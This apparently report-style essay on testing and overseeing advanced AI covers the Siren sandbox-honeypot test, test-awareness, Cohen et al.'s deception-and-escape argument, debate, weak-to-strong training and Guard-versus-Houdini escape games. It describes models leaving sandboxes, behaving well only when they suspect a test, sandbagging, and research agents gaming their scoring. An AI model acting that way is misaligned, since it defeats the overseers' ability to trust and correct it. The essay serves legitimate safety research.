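O'Rahilly and Kaviani's test, Siren, measures models' tendency to leave their sandboxes, which had caused trouble before. It gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something that would help, such as a file or a password, outside it. According to a Chinese news report (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*), Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios in 26 weakened sandboxes, all inside a stronger outer one. The task may sound urgent, but nobody tells the model to leave the sandbox or gives it permission.

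Mythos 5 used what it found outside, without a reasonable justification, in 25.8% of scenarios. Mythos 5.1 did so in 12.7%, and Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models did so in between 0.6% and 1.6%. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives 39% for Mythos 5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, using what seems to be a broader measure that counts any use of credentials or files from outside.

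Anthropic also tried three safeguards together: describing the sandbox and its rules to the model, giving it a way to report weaknesses, and checking its actions before they ran. Misuse fell to 0% for five of the models and 0.1% for Mythos 5. Even if each model went through 1,700 independent scenarios, a result of 0% would not rule out about 1,800 failures in a million similar situations.

Mythos 5.2 also suspected tests unusually often. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic took a narrower measure, using tools that read a model's internal activity to find cases where the model treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. According to cheema, it found this in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.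 As cheema complains, these figures don't show whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

### Better conduct or better recognition

Mythos 5.2 may have learned either to respect boundaries or to recognise traps. Anthropic and AISI disagree about which of these explains the better behaviour of newer models, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

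There is some evidence that the improvement reflects better conduct. Anthropic had trained its newer models to respect such boundaries and thinks this may have contributed, though it doesn't fully know why they improved. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) also reports that the newest models still reached outside the sandbox, or tried to, in 21% to 32% of scenarios. A model that had recognised the trap from the start would have had little reason to do so, but a model might have become suspicious only when it found the bait.

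A small experiment suggests that models are getting better at recognising tests. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, but with stronger safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

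| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Testing these models only with the line would suggest that the new one cheats about an eighth as often as the old one, but without the line it cheats about three-fifths as often. Both explanations may therefore be partly true, although some of the improvement without the line could also come from suspicion the model already had. Fable 5.2 also cheated on a task with exploitable flaws that nobody had designed as a trap. peralice calls the work very tentative, and the table covers only one environment.

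Testers can best separate the explanations by changing what the model believes while keeping everything else the same. They could repeat peralice's comparison across hundreds of environments. They could also find the internal activity that represents suspicion, dampen it and run the test again. If misconduct stays rare, the model's conduct has probably improved. If misconduct rises sharply, suspicion was holding it down, provided the dampening didn't disturb anything else.

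Developers could also compare a model's behaviour in tests with records of its real use, matching situations as closely as possible by how much they tempt the model to misbehave. This is the most direct evidence, but it comes after release, and if a model misbehaves only when a rare opportunity arises, the records may contain no sign of it for years.

### The dilemma of testing a capable planner

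These methods all assume that testers can sometimes control what the system believes. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, who include Bengio and Russell, argue that this will fail for sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, systems that choose plans by how well they serve a goal over a long period. The argument can be set out as follows:

1. A sufficiently capable long-term planner has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control if it gets the opportunity.
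2. It can tell whether a test offers a real opportunity.
3. If the opportunity is real, the planner may take it, so the test is unsafe.
4. If the opportunity is not real, the planner behaves well whether or not it is dangerous, so the test is uninformative.
5. Therefore, no test of its behaviour is both safe and informative.

The claim about incentives extends the argument about the coffee robot and its off switch. It applies best to a system that pursues one goal over years. Anthropic found that in the four incidents its models stayed within the scope of their exercises, and that in some cases they tried to stop the task. A model that takes the nearest shortcut will often take it in a test too, which makes it easier to catch than one that can wait.

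The argument depends on the claim that the planner can recognise a real opportunity, because a convincing fake would be both safe and informative. In Carlsmith's terms, a system might rebel only when it believes its chance of success exceeds 60%. A test that visibly offers a 30% chance would not reveal what it would do with an 80% chance. Testers have to make it believe its chance is 80% while the true chance is close to zero.

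Safe tests can still reveal misconduct in present models. AISI's July test was unsafe because it connected Mythos 5 to the real world, but the researchers later saw similar misconduct in simulated copies of the test, where no real person could be hurt. Siren caught the same model misbehaving in about a quarter of its scenarios. So the dilemma doesn't yet apply to every frontier model, although with Mythos 5.2 it is already hard to say how much a good result means.

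### Possible ways out

**Gradual increases in ability.** Bostrom suggested that developers could make a system more capable in small steps and test it at each one. While the system is weak, it is easier to fool and can do only limited harm, even if a test gives it a real opportunity. But a system that plans ahead has a reason to wait before misbehaving only once it understands that it is being tested and may get a better chance later. Its behaviour in tests may then improve. The fall in misuse from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 could mean either that each version was more trustworthy than the last or that each was more careful around traps.

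Small steps are still much better than large ones if testers measure evaluation invariance at each step. peralice found almost no effect in Fable 5.1 but a large one in Fable 5.2. A developer who had planned to stop at such a gap would have had a clear signal.

AIAIAI.FYI advises people who build test environments to use realistic data and tool responses, because inconsistencies can reveal to a system that it is being tested. Testers could also copy situations from real use. Realistic tests might even restrain a system with bad goals, because it couldn't tell them from real opportunities to act on those goals. If it would succeed at 80% of real opportunities, but only one in ten apparent opportunities is real, its chance of success at any apparent opportunity is 8%.

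Testing a system in faked situations works only as long as testers are better at making fakes than the system is at spotting them, and a superintelligence would probably be better at spotting them. Testers may be able to fake a company for a week, but not five years of consistent world news, so a patient system could also pass every test by behaving well until it saw evidence that nobody could have faked.

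AISI interviewed 25 experts for its report *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, and they disagreed about whether evidence from current traps is meaningful.

The most promising reply is to look for evidence inside the model, because this doesn't depend on fooling the system. A system that controls its behaviour may have less control over the internal activity that produces it. If testers could see that a system was behaving well because it expected a better opportunity to misbehave later, they wouldn't need to offer it one. But the detectors have to work on a system whose true intentions nobody knows. In AISI's auditing game, a detector pointed to a sandbagging model, but the testers didn't trust the detector.

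AISI also warns that people can interpret the internal activity of today's models partly because of how developers happen to build them, and that developers may build future models differently. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that help people monitor models are weakening, some faster than they expected.

**Learning from weaker systems.** Researchers can train a small model to misbehave only when it believes nobody is testing it, and see which methods catch it. Because they know the model misbehaves, they can measure how often each method succeeds, which is impossible with a system whose tendencies are unknown. This is well worth doing, and a method that fails on a small model is a poor choice for a large one. A method that works on the small model may still fail on a larger one. Jones and colleagues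 could check their forecasts against tens of thousands of further requests to the same model, but nobody can check a forecast about a superintelligence without building one.

### Should such systems be built?

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build sufficiently capable long-term planners, and that governments should strictly control the resources needed to build them. The failure of behavioural tests supports this conclusion only if no other evidence, such as a proof or a reliable reading of the system's internal activity, could show that the system was safe, and if the possible harm is too great to accept without such evidence.

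The second of these is easy to accept for a system that could permanently escape human control, just as nobody would license a reactor because it was impossible to test. The first is true today but may not stay true, so the argument supports a ban that lasts until somebody has a better kind of evidence, which may never happen. Such a ban would also allow systems that aren't long-term planners, such as a predictor of the kind Bengio later proposed.

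Deciding which systems are "sufficiently capable" is difficult in practice. Regulators can't rely on a test, because the ban is meant to stop such systems from being built and tested at all. They could control resources instead, but a limit on computing power becomes less effective as algorithms improve. A limit on how far ahead a system plans is no easier to use, because present agents already work for hours or days and no obvious line separates them from a system that plans years ahead.

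*Position* (2025) argues for regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Such a rule might require a person's approval after every 50 actions, which an inspector could check more easily than a rule about goals. But an agent with a long-term plan could behave well for 50 actions at a time, so the person approving the next 50 would have to understand the purpose of those actions.

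## Judging a system that knows more than its judges

Anyone who approves an agent's work has to be able to tell good work from bad, but even experts sometimes misjudge the work of today's best systems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, October 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics. Specialists in eleven areas supplied the problems and solutions. The problems extend known results by known methods, and a world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. Each answer is a hard-to-guess number or short list of numbers, so a program can mark it.

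Five agents attempted every problem twice, once with web access and once without.

| Agent | Solved with web access | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Each agent had only one run under each condition, so small differences mean little. With web access, Astra cost less than $3 per problem.

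Chandra and colleagues initially gave Astra a lower score because they had marked several of its answers wrong. When they went back to the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and Astra was right in every one of these cases. No agent solved the one problem Astra still failed, and its intended solution involved some play on the wording of the question.

The better a system is, the more likely it is that the answer key is at fault when the two disagree. Suppose the key is wrong on 4% of problems, the system's mistakes are independent of the key's, and the two never give the same wrong answer. A system that is wrong 40% of the time disagrees with the key on 42% of problems, and the key is wrong in only 9% of those disagreements. A system that is wrong 2% of the time disagrees with the key on 6% of problems, and the key is wrong in 68% of those. An examiner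 who always trusts the key will therefore wrongly side with it in most of its disagreements with the stronger system.

The physicists could settle each disagreement by redoing the calculation. If Astra had made the same mistake as the answer key, nobody would have had a reason to check.

### What a judge can tell apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) offers a theory of what a judge can establish about a system that may see more than the judge does. It starts from a partition, which sorts all possible inputs into groups whose members an agent cannot tell apart. One partition is at least as fine as another if it separates every pair of inputs that the other separates. Mahran assumes that an agent gives the same reply to inputs it cannot tell apart.

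Two theorems follow:

- **Emulation from above.** If a system's partition is at least as fine as the evaluator's, the system can behave exactly like an agent that sees only what the evaluator sees. It can also pass every test the evaluator can grade, provided that each question has an acceptable answer.
- **Detection from below.** If a system cannot tell apart two inputs that have no acceptable answer in common, it fails on at least one of them. An evaluator who can tell them apart exposes the system by trying both.

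The theorems point in opposite directions because an agent can ignore a distinction it sees but cannot respond to one it doesn't see.

Suppose the inputs are four worked solutions to arithmetic problems. Solutions 1 and 2 end with the answer 7, while solutions 3 and 4 end with 9. The reasoning is sound in 1 and 3 but flawed in 2 and 4. The evaluator reads only the final answer, so it can distinguish only {1, 2} from {3, 4}.

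Mahran's "echo test" has the evaluator send an input and accept any reply that it cannot distinguish from what it sent. Mahran proves that no other test this evaluator can grade would establish more about what a system can tell apart. Four systems might do as follows:

| System | Its groups | Replies to 1, 2, 3, 4 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads answer and reasoning | {1} {2} {3} {4} | 1, 1, 3, 3 | Passes |
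| Reads only the answer | {1, 2} {3, 4} | 1, 1, 3, 3 | Passes |
| Reads neither | {1, 2, 3, 4} | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Fails on 3 and 4 |
| Reads only the reasoning | {1, 3} {2, 4} | 1, 2, 1, 2 | Fails on 3 and 4 |

The system that reads everything has chosen to behave like the one that reads only the answer, so the evaluator cannot tell them apart. A pass shows that a system sees at least as much as the evaluator, but not how much more. An evaluator who treated failure as a sign of concealment would wrongly suspect the two systems that are doing their best and miss the one that is hiding something.

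Mahran recommends improving the evaluator. Asking the system harder questions does not solve the problem, because the evaluator still cannot see what it is missing. In the example, a second judge who reads only the reasoning would separate {1, 3} from {2, 4}, and the two judges together could tell all four solutions apart. A system that passed their joint test would have shown that it reads the reasoning. A system that kept replying 1, 1, 3, 3 would now fail on 2 and 4, but the judges still wouldn't know whether it was hiding an ability or lacked one. Even a very careful second judge would add nothing if they also read only the answer.

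### How far the theorems reach

An evaluator can be sure of exposing a weaker system only by trying every input, which is easy with four inputs and impossible with a realistic number. Suppose there are a million possible inputs, and the system fails to distinguish just one pair that the evaluator can tell apart. It gives both inputs the same reply, so if that reply is right for one of them, the system makes only one error in a million. Testers who try 1,000 inputs at random have a 0.1% chance of finding it.

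A system whose replies are partly random may also pass by luck. Mahran shows that if a system cannot tell two inputs apart, it has at most a one-in-four chance of passing the echo test on both. If testers try each input five times, that chance falls to at most 4⁻⁵, or about one in 1,000.

A more serious limitation is that a system can tell inputs apart without being able to do a task with them. Most people can hear whether a violin is in tune, but far fewer can play one. A language model that passes the echo test by repeating its prompt word for word can already, in Mahran's sense, tell every prompt from every other. Its mistakes come from failing to do the task, so the theorem about exposing a weaker system has little bearing on it.

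The theorem about emulation is more relevant to a superintelligence, but it shows only that suitable replies exist. The system would still have to work them out, which requires knowing what the evaluator can see and how a weaker system would behave. An evaluator may detect an imperfect imitation, but only by knowing how a system that is actually weaker behaves. Mahran's result also covers only a system that stays the same. In AISI's auditing game, further training worked best against sandbagging, and it changes the system.

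Within those limits, the result is a serious problem for the inability argument, because a developer who relies only on a system's behaviour to show that it lacks an ability has to assume the system is cooperating.

### When checking is easier than producing

Judges don't always need to match the system they are judging, because checking an answer can be much easier than producing it. A head teacher may fail to draw up a timetable for 60 classes after a week's work, but still be able to check a finished one in an hour by looking for teachers booked in two rooms at once. In Mahran's terms, the head teacher has to distinguish working timetables from faulty ones, but doesn't need to know how to make one. Machine-checked proofs apply the same idea to mathematics.

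This works because everything the head teacher needs is on the page and the possible faults are few. Checking that something has no hidden fault is much harder, and when the producer may be hostile, it can be harder than producing the thing. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number as its input. Trying every possible input at a billion per second would take about 585 years, but a malicious programmer could add a single line that makes the program misbehave on one of them. Reviewers can read the code instead, but that helps only if they understand it.

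Checking also fails when the effects of an answer appear late. Suppose a government asks a superintelligence for one pension reform a year, and it takes ten years to learn whether each one worked. After 15 years, the government has results for only five reforms. Even if all five succeeded, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be about 45%, and the advice would have come from much older versions of the system.

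The government could ask for predictions that can be checked sooner, such as how many people will have joined the scheme by next year. A wrong prediction would be a warning, so this is worth doing. But a reform may look excellent in the first year and still ruin the scheme in the eighth, and a system pursuing that outcome would have good reason to get the early predictions right.

Sometimes the outcome needed to check a system's prediction or advice never occurs. If a judge jails a suspect because a system predicts another crime, nobody learns whether the suspect would have committed it. People also usually don't learn what would have happened if they had followed advice they rejected.

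People often trust experts they don't understand because of their track records. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, discusses the philosopher Joseph Raz's view that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. They need not understand its reasoning, but they must be able to judge its performance independently. Rost argues that a radical gap in ability threatens that condition. A patient can tell whether the pain has stopped, but a government considering an AI system's ten-year plan has no comparable evidence and may end up judging the plan by how convincing it sounds. The experiments on AI persuasion suggest that this would be a poor guide to the plan's quality.

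Researchers have therefore looked for ways to help weak judges assess answers they cannot check directly. Three methods of scalable oversight are comparing a system's answers with each other, having two systems argue, and training a strong system on a weak judge's verdicts.

### Consistency checks

A judge who cannot tell whether any single answer is right may still notice that two answers contradict each other. If a forecaster gives a team a 50% chance of winning a tournament and a 40% chance of reaching the final, at least one forecast is wrong, and a judge can see this without knowing anything about football. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turned this into a general method in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*. They choose questions whose true answers must satisfy a known relation, then search for cases where the system's answers violate it.

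They first tried this on Leela Chess Zero, a chess program far stronger than any human. The program rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. If a position has no pawns and neither side can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change its rating. In 200,000 such positions, the rating changed by more than 0.1 in 6.1% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. In one position from a master-level game, the program put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, but after that move it put the chance at zero.

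Letting the program search eight times as many positions before answering cut the number of failures by a factor of only three to seven. Fluri and colleagues also found up to nine times as many large failures when they searched for them deliberately as when they sampled positions at random. Random checks may therefore miss most of the serious inconsistencies in a very strong system.

They also tested two OpenAI language models, now long out of date, on 380 questions about the future. The table gives the share of cases in which a model broke a rule by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

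| Rule | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Rewording a question does not change the forecast | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise, or only fall, do so over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Conditional chances obey Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 did much better on the simple rules but only slightly better on Bayes' rule, which requires that *P*(*A* | *B*)*P*(*B*) = *P*(*B* | *A*)*P*(*A*). Fluri and colleagues then told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Violations of the first rule fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but violations of the rewording rule rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Making a system pass one check may therefore do little to make it more consistent in general, and testers can write only a limited number of checks.

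Researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, then asked again after changing the suspects' criminal records. In 78 cases, the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. They also tested a separate model that predicts whether a case involves a human rights violation. When it had predicted no violation, the prediction reversed half the time after they reworded the fact the model had relied on most.

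Some inconsistencies are more serious than others. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures them by the profit that somebody could guarantee by betting against the forecaster. Suppose a forecaster gives both an event and its opposite a 60% chance, and will pay 60 cents for a ticket on either one that pays $1 if it comes true. A bettor can sell it one ticket of each kind for $1.20 and will have to pay out exactly $1 either way, which guarantees a profit of 20 cents. The paper's own measure uses a market in which prices move with each bet. This makes it more sensitive to errors near 0% and 100%, which is useful because a 1% risk of disaster is very different from a 3% risk.

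But consistent answers may all be wrong. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance passes checks based on opposites, rewording and Bayes' rule, even though its forecasts contain no information. Fluri and colleagues suggest that telling the truth consistently may be easier than lying consistently, in which case consistency checks might catch a liar. That is a reasonable hope with people and today's models, but a superintelligence that could remember and compare thousands of its own answers would probably find consistent lying much easier than they do.

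### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed the method in 2018. They hoped each debater would have the ability and the incentive to point out the other's mistakes.

Suppose a claim depends on two smaller claims, each of which depends on two more, and so on for 20 levels. The bottom level has about a million simple facts, too many for the judge to check. If the claim is false, at least one of those facts must be false. At each level, the honest debater names a smaller claim that is false, and the other debater has to defend it. After 20 rounds, the judge has to check only one simple fact.

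Irving and colleagues describe this using computational complexity. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can decide questions in the class NP, those with short proofs. With ideal debaters, the same judge could decide questions in PSPACE, which computer scientists believe is much larger. PSPACE includes questions such as whether the first player can force a win in certain complicated games.

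In real arguments, many claims depend on judgement or on a lot of weak evidence, so no single fact settles them. One side may also be easier to argue, whether or not it is true. The two debaters might even cooperate to mislead the judge, especially if they are copies of the same system.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested debate with many language models of different strengths. Two models argued opposite sides of a question for three rounds. A third model then chose a winner from the transcript, without seeing any source text the debaters had. On three of four question sets, more capable models were better judges. On one set, about common misconceptions, more capable debaters were no better at winning. These results are encouraging because they suggest that improving the judge can help even when the debaters improve too, but better judges gained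 little on the fourth set.

### Training a strong system on weak labels

If people cannot judge a superintelligence's answers well, their mistakes will go into any training that uses their ratings. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this problem at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the people:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers to a task and used it to label new examples, mistakes included.
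2. They trained a large model on those labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct answers to find the best it could do.

They then measured how much of the gap between the small model and the large model's best performance the weak labels had recovered:

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%, the student has recovered half the gap.

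The student can outperform its teacher because it may already have learned the task in pretraining, so the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities to use. The danger is that it instead learns to predict the teacher's answers, including the mistakes.

Burns and colleagues found that on 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its teacher was a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released four years earlier. Rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers, even when the teacher disagreed, raised this to nearly 80%. But when the task was to predict which of a chatbot's answers people would prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This was the worst result, and the task was the most relevant one because developers use such predictions to train assistants. When the teacher was much weaker than the student, the student's accuracy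 often rose during training and then fell as it started to copy the teacher's errors.

They also gave two reasons a superintelligence might be harder to teach. Their large models were trained on text by people who could do these tasks, but nobody has written superhuman answers for a model to learn from. A superintelligence might also imitate human judges' mistakes more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because it would know a great deal about people.

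Later studies have clarified when the method works. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the teacher lagged further behind the student. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) attributes the gains to differences in what the two models have learned. A student that starts at 60% might reach 75% with a teacher that is right only 70% of the time, because each has learned things the other hasn't. On this view, the method should help less as models become more alike. The paper also found that AI judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, as Mahran's theory predicts, since a judge cannot mark down an error it doesn't detect.

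Two theoretical papers from May 2026 support the idea that weak labels mainly draw out abilities the student model already has. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* proves, for a simplified model of learning, that a student trained on weak labels cannot surpass its teacher without pretraining. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* describes this training as strengthening features the student already has, but leaves open whether the student keeps its other skills.

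The most striking results come from research done by AI agents. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days adjusting earlier methods on two small models and recovered 23% of the gap in predicting which chat answers people prefer. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, which could run experiments and share their findings. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 93%, relied partly on a consistency check. It rewarded the student for being confident and for keeping the same preference when the two answers swapped places.

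The results did not transfer reliably. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, while the next best recovered 75% in mathematics and made coding worse. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect they applied it poorly and think it may still work.

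The agents also gamed the scoring. One found that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. Another was supposed to have the student judge whether programs were correct, but it ran the programs and read the results. The researchers caught these tricks and disqualified the entries. Anthropic concludes that evaluating ideas, rather than producing them, may become the bottleneck in such research, and warns that the ideas may become hard to verify.

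The experiments also rely on correct answers, which overseers of a superintelligence would lack. The agents could improve their methods because a server compared each attempt with those answers. If people had the answers, they wouldn't need a weak teacher. A method found on tasks with known answers might carry over to tasks without them, but the mixed results in coding and at Anthropic's own scale are a reason not to count on it.

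### Oversight as the gap grows

Engels and colleagues tried to measure how fast oversight gets worse as the overseer falls behind. They treated it as a contest between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to get past it. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess, in which the weaker player's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where *D* is the difference in rating. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player wins one game in eleven.

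Engels and colleagues give each model a general rating, taken from a public ranking of chatbots, and separate ratings as Guard and Houdini in each game. The separate ratings matter because general ability may help one side more than the other. The team expects extra ability to make no difference below some minimum, then to help steadily, and to stop helping once a player plays perfectly, as can happen in noughts and crosses.

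"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" tested three games besides debate. In Mafia, five villagers try to work out which player is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a fault in a program and another looks for it. In Wargames, a fictional company's AI tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it. More capable models were better Guards (the overseeing side) in all three games, but the effect was weak in Backdoor Code, where extra ability helped the Houdini (the side trying to evade oversight) much more. More capable Houdinis were mainly better at producing a fault that worked, and were no better at hiding it once they had one.

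Engels and colleagues then calculated what chains of overseers could achieve. People would start with a weak model they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that succeeded, they would trust the stronger model to oversee the next, and so on. Shorter steps are easier, but the chain then needs more of them, and every one has to succeed.

Suppose the final system's general rating is 800 points above the first overseer's, and ability helps both roles equally. The table uses the paper's formula to give the chance that the whole chain succeeds in two different games. When the players are equally capable, the first game favours the Guard by 400 points and the second favours neither side.

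| Steps in the chain | Game that favours the Guard | Game that favours neither side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 1% |
| 2 | 25% | 0.8% |
| 4 | 33% | 0.3% |
| 8 | 27% | 0.03% |

A chain more than triples the chance of success in the game that favours the Guard, although it still fails two times in three. In the even game, extra steps only add ways to fail. Finding forms of oversight that favour the overseer therefore seems more useful than adding overseers.

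For each of their own games, Engels and colleagues estimated the chance of success at a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of steps for that game.

| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The figure for debate is much less impressive than it looks, because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. All of these chances fall further as the gap grows. The risk also adds up if people have to repeat the process for each new generation of systems. Even if each attempt had a 90% chance of success, the chance of seven successes in a row would be less than half.

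These figures are not forecasts of whether people could control a superintelligence. All the models were well below that level and are now old, so the estimates for larger gaps extend a fitted line beyond the data. Engels and colleagues assume that greater ability always helps and that a failure at one step doesn't make failure at the next more likely. A model that one overseer has wrongly trusted might help its successor deceive people, which would make a chain more likely to fail than the formula predicts. The Houdinis were also only playing a part as instructed, and a model that describes an escape well may not be able to carry one out.

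However, real overseers could combine several methods, and could also inspect a system's internal activity, which no Guard could do. The games are most useful for comparing oversight methods, since a method that already favours the Houdini with today's models is a poor choice for stronger ones.

The games also have one advantage that real supervision lacks. Engels and colleagues knew which player was the Mafia and could run the faulty program to confirm the fault. If a real system fooled its overseers, they would record the result as a success.

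## Can safe containment be proved, or proved impossible?

Overseers who can't tell when a system has fooled them would prefer a proof that it cannot do harm. A proof covers every case, including those nobody thought to test, and stays valid however intelligent the system becomes. Some computer scientists argue that such a proof is impossible for a superintelligence, while others argue that safety requires one. The argument for impossibility relies on two old theorems about what one program can determine about another.

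### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which a program will do. Suppose a short program tries every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and exponents *n* of 3 or more, and stops if it finds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. It never stops, but proving this means proving Fermat's Last Theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years.

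The halting problem is to find one method that works for every program and every input, and that always gives the right answer in a finite time. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that there is no such method:

1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect checker.
2. Somebody else writes a program, Contrary, that runs the checker on Contrary's own code.
3. If the checker answers "finishes", Contrary enters an endless loop. If it answers "runs forever", Contrary stops at once.
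4. Both answers are wrong, so the checker is not perfect.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares the checker to a library catalogue that lists whether each book will have a sequel. A writer looks up their own book and does the opposite of what is listed, so the entry is wrong.

A more powerful checker would not solve the problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) considers a machine with a "halting oracle", an imaginary device that can always tell whether an ordinary program will halt. Even this machine cannot always tell whether machines with the same oracle will halt.

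In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost any question about what programs do. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide whether a program has a given behavioural property, if some programs have that property and others don't. So no method can decide, for every program, whether it ever deletes a file or harms a person. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines, which is easy to decide.

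### A program that does harm if another one stops

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to AI. They imagine a function, Harm, that decides whether running a program on a given input would harm people. A second function, Control, blocks the program if the answer is yes and lets it run if the answer is no. Perfect containment needs a perfect Harm function, and they prove that there isn't one:

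1. Take any program *T*, and write a new program that first runs *T* in isolation and then does something harmful.
2. The new program does harm exactly when *T* finishes.
3. A perfect Harm function could therefore tell us whether *T* finishes, whatever *T* is.
4. Turing proved that this is impossible.

The proof assumes that the checker has to deal with every possible program. Alfonseca and colleagues justify this by assuming that a superintelligence can run any program, on an input as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that "total containment" is incomputable, and that the error rate can at best be very small, but never zero. They don't expect help from formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check software. It works only on restricted kinds of program, and they think a machine that is supposed to end poverty or epidemics could not operate under those restrictions.

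The proof also assumes that a solution must never allow a harmful program or block a harmless one. A box that blocks every program lets no harm through, and it fails this standard only because it also blocks harmless programs. A more useful checker could let a program run only if it came with a valid proof of harmlessness. This checker would still make mistakes, but only by blocking safe programs, so the unavoidable errors don't have to create any risk of catastrophe.

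*Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) studies checkers that may answer "don't know". Suppose a variant of Contrary loops forever if the checker answers "finishes", and stops if it gives any other answer. A checker that never makes a mistake has to answer "don't know", and the program then stops. Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that it will stop, but the checker can't give that answer. So a cautious checker that is never wrong will reject some programs that people can see are fine. This matters little if those programs were all written to contradict the checker, but much more if they include most useful AI systems.

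### One program instead of every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge replied within two months. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the mathematics but rejects the conclusion. It argues that engineers only have to verify the program they are about to run, not every possible program, and they can write it so that it is easy to check. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement.

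The reply also disputes the assumption that a superintelligence must be able to run any program. Engineers could build one that doesn't run every program. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program by hand, but people have reasons for choosing which calculations to do.

Turing's theorem never makes a question about a single program undecidable. For any one program, either a checker that always prints "harmful" or a checker that always prints "harmless" gives the right answer. The difficulty is finding out which checker is right, which people may or may not manage to do.

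Alfonseca and colleagues' own example has since shown this. They discuss "busy beavers", the programs for a very simple kind of computer that write as many symbols as possible before stopping. No method can identify them at every size, and in 2021 about 40 programs with five internal states were still unsettled. In 2024 an online collaboration called bbchallenge settled the last of them with a computer-checked proof that covers all roughly 17 trillion programs of that size.

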